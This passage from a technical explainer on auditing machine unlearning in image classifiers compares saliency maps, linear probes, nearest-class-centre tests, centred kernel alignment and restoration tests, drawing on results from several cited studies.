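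The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the picture. Plain gradients can give the correct answer if the change is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues tested all five methods on trained networks. On tables of numerical data, the three simpler methods sometimes did much better than guessing, but on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 every method was close to chance. These image tests concerned single pixels, and judging whole regions may be easier.

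Bilodeau and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and their theorem doesn't apply to it directly. At the last layer of a standard ResNet, setting every feature in a cell to zero lowers the score by exactly that cell's raw value in the Grad-CAM map. In the 2×2 example, doing this to the top-left cell lowers the score from 1.25 to 0.25. The raw value doesn't give the exact effect of changing the pixels under that cell, because such a change passes through all the convolutional layers and can affect other cells too.

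Their alternative is to change the input and rerun the network. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in some pixels can move the output by more than 1%. With ten pixels, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. By their formula, five runs are enough for one pixel. An unlearning study could instead mask one region at a time and compare how much the score drops in the unlearned and retrained models. On a 7×7 grid, this takes 49 runs per picture.

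### Four combinations of maps and outputs

The following cases assume the analyst compared saliency maps for a class that all the models learned. A match means the unlearned model's maps fall within the spread of maps from models retrained with different seeds.

#### Maps and outputs both match

If the saliency maps match, the unlearned model may resemble a retrained one internally, but it may also rely on the same regions for a different reason, or retain the forgotten class in features that its head ignores. Before interpreting the match, the analyst should check that the original model does not match the retrained one in the same comparison. The analyst should then freeze the features of the unlearned and retrained models and train a new head on each to recognise the forgotten class. If the new head does much better on the unlearned model's features, the two models' features differ despite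 their matching maps and outputs.

#### Maps match but outputs differ

The analyst should first compare the raw maps, since scaling hides differences in strength. In a standard ResNet, if two raw maps agree in every cell before ReLU, the scores for that class can differ only because of the bias terms in the models' heads. If the biases match too, any difference in the predictions must come from other classes' scores, so the analyst should map those classes next. A difference in bias alone is not evidence that the features differ, and it is easy to reverse.

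#### Maps differ but outputs match

A mismatch may mean that the two heads weight similar features differently, or that the networks use different evidence for the same answer. A photograph of a car often contains more evidence than a network needs, since either the wheel or the headlight could be enough. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If equally good networks rely on different features, a faithful ranking has to change from one network to the next. Wang and colleagues point out that a single prediction places only one constraint on many unknown importance values, so infinitely many solutions fit it. Training can also alter maps without altering predictions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a similar effect for attention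 weights in text models.

This kind of mismatch is therefore weak evidence of failed unlearning, even when it is larger than the variation between random seeds. A better test is to cover each region where the maps disagree and record how much each network's score drops. An even better one uses pictures in which the two kinds of evidence conflict, such as the photographs of doctors whom the biased network took for nurses.

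#### Maps and outputs both differ

A mismatch on the forgotten pictures can result from failed unlearning, overshooting, general damage or different training recipes. If the maps also disagree on retained pictures, that would suggest damage or a difference in training.

If the two models' saliency maps differ only on forgotten pictures, the analyst can attach the original model's head to the unlearned model's features. If the old predictions return, the features still contain the information that the old head used. If they don't, the information may be gone, or the features may have shifted so that the old head no longer fits them. Training a new head is the only way to tell which. The old head can't be used to test the retrained model this way, because separately trained networks arrange their features differently.

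### Why even identical weights do not prove removal

If an unlearned model had exactly the same weights as a model someone could have trained without the forget set, all its outputs and saliency maps would match that model's too. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even identical weights would not prove that the forget set had been unlearned, because training can reach the same weights with or without a particular example.

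The simplest case is a training set with two copies of the same photograph. If the owner of one copy asks for its deletion, the company could claim that it had used only the other. Thudi and colleagues show that the problem is much more general. Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest company could therefore go through its training records and replace every batch that contains the deleted example with a similar one that doesn't. They call this *forging*. A substitute batch B′ passes inspection at step *t* if

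‖wₜ₊₁ − g(wₜ, B′)‖ ≤ ε

wₜ and wₜ₊₁ are the recorded weights before and after the step, and g(wₜ, B′) gives the weights the substitute batch would have produced. The tolerance ε allows for small numerical differences between computers. The company changes only the records, but the model now appears to have been trained without the example.

Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. For batches of *b* examples, the chance that an update differs from the average update by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² is the variance for a single example. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, by drawing many random batches and keeping the one with the closest update. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when all the substitutes came from a subset of 1,000 pictures, a sixtieth of the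 training data.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that an auditor has to check whether the company carried it out. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider verify that a computation took place without seeing the data. It includes defences against two known ways of forging.

Later work suggests that forging is harder than it first seemed. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves for linear regression and one-layer networks that the set of data points with nearly the same gradient as a given example is very small, and extends the result to broader classes of models. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which an auditor could detect by testing the batches in the records. The paper also cites findings by Suliman and colleagues that forged batches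 typically cause larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does. These results help an auditor who can inspect the training records, but not someone who has only the final model and its saliency maps.

The formal definition of unlearning is stricter than the argument about identical weights suggests, because it compares whole distributions of weights. Thudi and colleagues reply that a forger could match these distributions too, by manipulating how the substitute batches are sampled. To rule this out, the definition has to specify the retraining procedure, and someone has to check that the company followed it.

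Resemblance to a retrained model is still useful evidence about behaviour. Someone who wants a camera system to stop recognising her has good reason to care whether it treats her photographs as a retrained system would, but finding out whether the company carried out a deletion procedure requires evidence about the procedure itself. Thudi and colleagues answer "Not exactly" when they ask whether their argument jeopardises all earlier progress on unlearning.

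The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues shows that tests of resemblance can be informative. It produces only a lower bound on ε, so it can disprove a claim of unlearning but not confirm one. Still, the bounds were very small for model clipping and rewind-to-delete, which have mathematical guarantees, and high for methods without guarantees. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that definitions based on a retrained model capture the right intuition, but notes that auditors generally cannot check them. It proposes instead to test the model's outputs for statistical independence, which requires no retrained model.

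## Testing internal features directly

Several tests examine a network's features without its original classification head, whereas a Grad-CAM map reflects both together. Like the maps, these tests need a retrained model for comparison, because a network that has never trained on cars can still have features that distinguish cars from everything else.

### Linear probes

To run a linear probe, an analyst freezes the network's features and trains a new linear classifier on them, using labelled pictures of every class, including the forgotten one. The analyst then measures the new classifier's accuracy on test pictures of the forgotten class. High accuracy means the features still hold enough information to recognise the class, whatever the network's original classifier predicts.

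Gao and colleagues probed ResNet-18 networks that had unlearned one class. The table gives accuracy on that class, averaged over ten choices of class for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100. NegGrad+ raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on retained images and diverge from them on forgotten ones. The nearest-centre column shows results from the next test.

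| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 93.99% | 75.00% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.35% | 47.06% | 85.20% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 47.67% | 89.71% | 89.63% | 73.80% |
| Random relabelling | 0% | 92.49% | 80.25% | 79.00% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.57% | 93.70% | 77.80% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.79% | 55.30% | 72.40% |
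| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.09% | 52.00% | 67.20% |

On CIFAR-10, random relabelling and SalUn reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but a probe of their internal features recovered almost all of the original model's accuracy. The retrained models also reached 77.35% when probed, although they had never trained on the class, evidently because features that distinguish trucks from ships and frogs also help to recognise cars. The evidence of failed unlearning is therefore how far a model's probe accuracy exceeds that of the retrained models, which is about 15 points for random relabelling and SalUn. SCRUB does not exceed it, but its 74.79% would look like a failure if Gao and colleagues had not probed the retrained models.

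On CIFAR-100, the retrained models scored higher than the original and every unlearned model, so the probe found no excess for any method and had no power to detect a failure. The sample was only five classes, and the original's score had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across them. The new classifier may also have favoured the added class, since accuracy on retained pictures was lower with the probe (74.09%) than with the retrained models' own heads (76.01%).

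Gao and colleagues also applied the unlearning methods to the head alone, which left the features exactly as they were in the original model. On CIFAR-10, every method still reduced forget accuracy to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on retained classes above 93%. Gao and colleagues explain this by neural collapse, a pattern in thoroughly trained classifiers where the features of each class gather tightly around their average and the head's weights for the class point in the same direction as that average. They prove that if the averages stay fixed, a gradient-ascent method turns the forgotten class's weights to point the opposite way. The class score then becomes negative, which could leave the Grad-CAM map largely blank.

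They propose to prevent this by tying each class's weights to its average feature during unlearning. With the UNSIR method, this lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.16%, far below that of the retrained models. That is too low if the aim is to match retraining, but it may suit someone who wants to remove the whole concept. The approach worked badly with random relabelling, because the network still labelled 80.70% of the forgotten class correctly.

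Probe scores from different papers are not comparable. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used the same architecture and datasets as Gao and colleagues, but its probe recognised 91.8% of the forgotten class in retrained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 77.35% for theirs. To compare models, an analyst has to train all the probes with the same images and settings.

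*Source-Free Class Relearning* also objects that a probe learns from labelled pictures of the forgotten class, so it may build a new region for that class instead of finding an old one. Subtracting the retrained models' score corrects for much of this, because probes trained on those models can also build a new region.

### Nearest-class-centre classification

This test involves no training. The analyst averages the features of labelled pictures in each class to get its centre, μ, and assigns each test picture *x*, with features h(x), to the class with the nearest centre:

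predicted class = the *k* with the smallest ‖h(x) − μₖ‖

The result depends on whether the forgotten class forms a compact group, which a linear probe does not require. Suppose a network has two features. On the first, trucks are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and automobiles from 4 to 14. On the second, trucks are always 0 and automobiles are always 1. A linear probe can separate the classes perfectly using the second feature, but their centres are (5, 0) and (9, 1), so an automobile at (4, 1) is only 1.4 from the truck centre and 5 from its own.

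Retraining tends to leave the forgotten class in this kind of state. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' retrained models scored 47.06%, well below their probe score, while SalUn scored 93.70%. This 47-point gap is three times the gap in the probe scores. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, the retrained models scored higher than the original (71.20% versus 60.00%), so the test could not have detected a failure there.

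### Testing SalUn's choice of weights

SalUn's mask restricts unlearning to the weights that respond most strongly to the forget set. To test whether this choice of weights matters, Habbati and colleagues ran random relabelling with SalUn's mask, with a random mask of the same size, and with no mask, each time starting from the same trained ResNet-18. They kept the learning rate, number of epochs and training on retained pictures identical. They repeated this for ten classes and three seeds on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

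One test was a few-shot version of the nearest-centre test, which builds the forgotten class's centre from only five pictures. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 93.2% of the class with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask. Retrained networks scored 41.5%, and an untrained network scored 25.5%. The untrained network's score shows how much comes from the pictures and the architecture.

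Habbati and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences of up to 5 points as negligible, and used an equivalence test to check whether the differences were smaller than that. The probe scores were equivalent on both datasets. The few-shot scores were too, except on CIFAR-100, where they varied too much to tell.

The likely reason is that the choice of weights was already narrow. On CIFAR-10, before any mask was applied, about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget set's error was in the last two groups of layers and the head. SalUn's masks were also not specific to a class. Their overlap was 0.397 with masks for other classes and 0.395 with masks computed from the retain set, compared with 0.333 expected by chance.

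Habbati and colleagues then froze the head and the last group of layers, so unlearning could change only the earlier layers. Forget accuracy still fell to 0–4%. The table compares the resulting features with those from SalUn and retraining.

| Model | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Five-picture centre, CIFAR-10 | Five-picture centre, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 98.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 25.5% |
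| Early layers only | 96.8% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained | 91.8% | 87.4% | 41.5% | 25.4% |

On CIFAR-100, SalUn's few-shot score matches that of the retrained networks, but its probe score is about 5 points higher than theirs. The early-layer version has about the same probe score as SalUn, with a few-shot score of 59.0%. Changing the late layers had therefore moved the forgotten class's features without making the class harder to separate, so a nearest-centre score that matches retraining needs to be checked with a probe. These results cover one architecture and one unlearning objective, so they don't rule out a benefit from SalUn's mask elsewhere.

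### Centred kernel alignment

Individual features of separately trained networks do not correspond, since channel 17 may respond to wheels in one and to grass in another. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing which pictures each network treats as similar. Let X be a table with a row for each picture and a column for each feature of one network, with each column's average subtracted, and let Y be the same for the other network. The usual linear version is

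CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ is a table with an entry for every pair of pictures, and an entry is high if the two pictures have similar features. The numerator multiplies the two networks' tables entry by entry and adds up the results. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two tables, and ranges from 0 to 1. If each network has only one feature, CKA equals the squared Pearson correlation. For example, if three pictures have the values (1, 0, −1) in one network and (1, −1, 0) in the other, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25.

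As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, CKA stays the same when the features are rotated or all multiplied by the same number, but not under other invertible linear changes. Multiplying a single channel by 10 can lower CKA considerably, although a probe could compensate by dividing one weight by 10. Because CKA measures overall resemblance, it can also stay high when a network loses a faint feature that was the only one separating cars from trucks. CKA therefore doesn't measure whether the forgotten class is recoverable.

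The standard estimate of CKA is also too high when there are few pictures, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. Two sets of 512 random features would have an estimated CKA of about 0.84 on 100 pictures and about 0.05 on 10,000. An analyst should use an unbiased estimate, or at least the same large number of pictures for every pair of models.

#### A range from ten retrained models

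Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten reference networks on CIFAR-10 with one class removed, using a different seed for each. They measured each model's average CKA with the ten references, and included an additional retrained network to show what score to expect from successful unlearning.

| Model | Forget accuracy | CKA with retrained models, forgotten pictures | CKA with retrained models, retained pictures |
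|---|---|---|---|
| Additional retrained model | 0% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac Unlearning | 0% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 0.891 |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, and POUR-D is designed to change the features. The additional retrained model scored 0.800, so an unlearned model should not be expected to reach 1. The original model scored 0.580, which leaves room for the test to detect a failure. POUR-D closed only 23% of the gap between these two scores. SCRUB and Amnesiac Unlearning had zero forget accuracy, but they moved the forgotten pictures' features further from the retrained model's than they had been before unlearning.

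SCRUB's probe score in Gao and colleagues' experiments was slightly below that of retrained models, so its low CKA is not evidence that it kept the class. CKA alone cannot distinguish features that still hold the class from features that unlearning has damaged. Yong and colleagues treat a model outside the range of the retrained networks as detectably different from them, but they do not conclude that a model inside that range has forgotten.

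#### Forgetting a hundred ImageNet classes

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tested unlearning on a larger scale by removing 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million pictures. They then compared features on three other collections: household objects (Office-Home), bird species (CUB) and a mixture of photographs, paintings and drawings (DomainNet-126). Besides CKA, they measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier worked with each network's features. This classifier labels a picture by a vote of the five most similar labelled ones.

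All the unlearned models had a higher CKA with the original model than with the retrained one. Pseudo-labelling, which gives each forgotten picture the original model's next-best label, came close to retraining on output accuracy. But its features classified 43.3% of the bird pictures correctly, almost the same as the original model's 43.4%, compared with 36.9% for the retrained model's. Gradient ascent, random relabelling and SalUn damaged the network. A version of SalUn that trained on the forget set alone reduced accuracy on retained training pictures to 19.7%.

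Kim and colleagues score each method's features by multiplying the average CKA with the retrained model by one minus the average gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy. The best method, DUCK, which pushes each forgotten picture towards the nearest wrong class, scored 0.85, and pseudo-labelling scored 0.84. They do not give a score for the original model, but the same formula gives about 0.81, so most of each method's score can be reached without any unlearning. The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because they compared the retrained model only with itself, which automatically gives a CKA of 1. Comparing it with a second retrained model would have shown what was achievable, although each retraining took more than three days.

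The original and retrained models were so similar partly because ImageNet has many related classes. If a few dog breeds are missing, a model can learn much the same features from the others. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 classes most similar to the collection used for testing, measured by the cosine similarity of average features. This lowered the CKA between the original and retrained models, which gave the test more power. As they increased the number of forgotten classes to 300, pseudo-labelling and DUCK kept high output scores, but their feature scores fell. They also warn that CKA is too insensitive to test whether a model has forgotten individual samples, since removing one picture hardly changes the overall arrangement of features.

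### Restoring forgotten behaviour

A restoration test tries to recover the answers an unlearned model gave before unlearning. The simplest version, which Yong and colleagues used, fine-tunes the model on a few of the forgotten pictures and counts the epochs until it recognises 90% of new pictures from the forgotten class. A retrained model will also learn the class this way, so relearning is evidence of a remaining trace only if the unlearned model does it faster.

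*Source-Free Class Relearning* restores a forgotten class without training on real images. It generates random feature vectors and runs them through the model's classification head. It keeps the head's labels for the vectors most confidently assigned to retained classes, and gives the forgotten class's label to the least confident ones. It then trains the head on both groups and tests it on real images. The forgotten class was substantially recoverable after several unlearning methods, but only some of those methods allowed more recovery than a matching retrained model did.

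Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, restored features inside a vision transformer. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For the class "bird" in CIFAR-10, they selected the 20 features that best signalled birds. Switching these off lowered accuracy on birds by at least 95 points and hardly affected the other classes. They then ran each picture through the original and unlearned models and changed every selected feature *j* in the unlearned one:

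new value = h_unlearned[j] + α · (h_original[j] − h_unlearned[j])

The remaining layers of the unlearned model processed the result. Jang and colleagues call the outcome *suppression* if the network recognises birds again and *deletion* if it does not. The table shows some of their results at layer 10 of 12.

| Method | Accuracy on birds before | After restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from the pretrained network | 0% | 99.40% |
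| Random relabelling | 0% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6.00% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.30% |
| CF-K | 12.20% | 27.20% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% |

Most of the 12 methods were highly restorable. EU-K, which resets some layers and retrains them, stayed at 0% in every layer tested. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class and that deleting it requires structural changes to the intermediate layers.

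The retrained model's 99.40% makes that conclusion doubtful. It started from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so its features probably represented birds, as Jang and colleagues point out. But pretraining does not explain how its head connected those features with the label "bird", for which it had no positive examples in CIFAR-10. The size of the intervention may explain it. With α = 1, the selected features would match the original model's, but Jang and colleagues set α to 10. If a feature was 0 in the unlearned model and 2 in the original, its new value was 20.

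The restored values also come from the original model, so the test shows whether the later layers can still use the original's bird features, not whether the unlearned model still produces them. EU-K may score 0% because its reset layers can no longer use those features, even if earlier layers still separate birds from other animals. A probe on the layers before the reset ones would help settle this. Tests with α = 1 and with a network retrained from random weights would show how much the other results depend on the setup.

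### Putting two models side by side

*Unlearning Comparator* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool for comparing any two models, such as an unlearned and a retrained one. For each class, it charts the difference in accuracy and shows which wrong labels the models choose and how confidently. It draws a two-dimensional scatterplot of each model's features and links the points for the same image. For each layer, it plots CKA with the original and retrained models. It also simulates membership inference attacks.

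In one example, the forgotten class's CKA at the start of the last group of layers was 0.246 after gradient ascent and 0.822 after SalUn. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that gradient ascent removed more of the class. But the low CKA was partly a sign of damage. In their scatterplots, gradient ascent had scattered the forgotten pictures across the whole feature space, while retraining moves them into neighbouring classes, such as dogs into cats.

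Linking single pictures can also reveal failures that averages hide. After gradient ascent on "bird", the unlearned model confidently gave some bird pictures non-animal labels such as "truck", which the retrained model rarely did. The tool only handles class forgetting with ten classes, and flattening hundreds of features into two dimensions can distort distances. It doesn't display saliency maps, though they would fit naturally beside the linked pictures.

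### The order of the tests

Output tests should come first, because a model whose forget or retain accuracy is far from that of the retrained models has already failed. Saliency maps can come next, since they require no further training once the retrained models exist. Feature tests should follow even if the maps match, because neither outputs nor maps can rule out that the model still encodes the forgotten class in features the head ignores.

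The probe is the most direct feature test for class forgetting. The analyst should run it on the original model, the unlearned model and several retrained ones, at the last layer and at least one earlier layer, and report how much higher it scores on the unlearned model than on the retrained ones. The nearest-centre test needs only the same features, and layer-by-layer CKA can then show where the models diverge. In one of Kim and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, CKA and nearest-neighbour classification took 38 seconds, compared with 1,002 for the accuracy tests. The restoration test should come last because its result depends on more choices, such as α. For sample forgetting, where the model still learns the same classes from the retained pictures, membership inference and comparisons of single pictures are more useful than these feature tests.

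If the saliency maps match but a probe detects the forgotten class clearly better in the unlearned model's features than in the retrained model's, the probe result should be used to judge whether the class is still recoverable. If the maps differ but feature tests give similar results for both models, the classification head is a likely cause of the difference.

A saliency map still shows location, which none of the feature tests does. A probe might recognise forgotten ships by the water around them, and its accuracy would not reveal this. In a ResNet, a probe on the last features works like any other classification head, so an analyst can compute a Grad-CAM map of its "ship" score. This also removes the main difficulty with class forgetting, because the probes on the unlearned and retrained models have both learned the forgotten class from real examples. Such maps would show whether the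 recoverable information lies on the ship or in the background, but none of these studies reports them.

Location matters even more when the network should forget a cue instead of a class. With a backdoor such as Hoang's white square, a saliency map can show that the "airplane" score still depends on the corner of the image. The analyst can then cover that corner and check whether the prediction changes.
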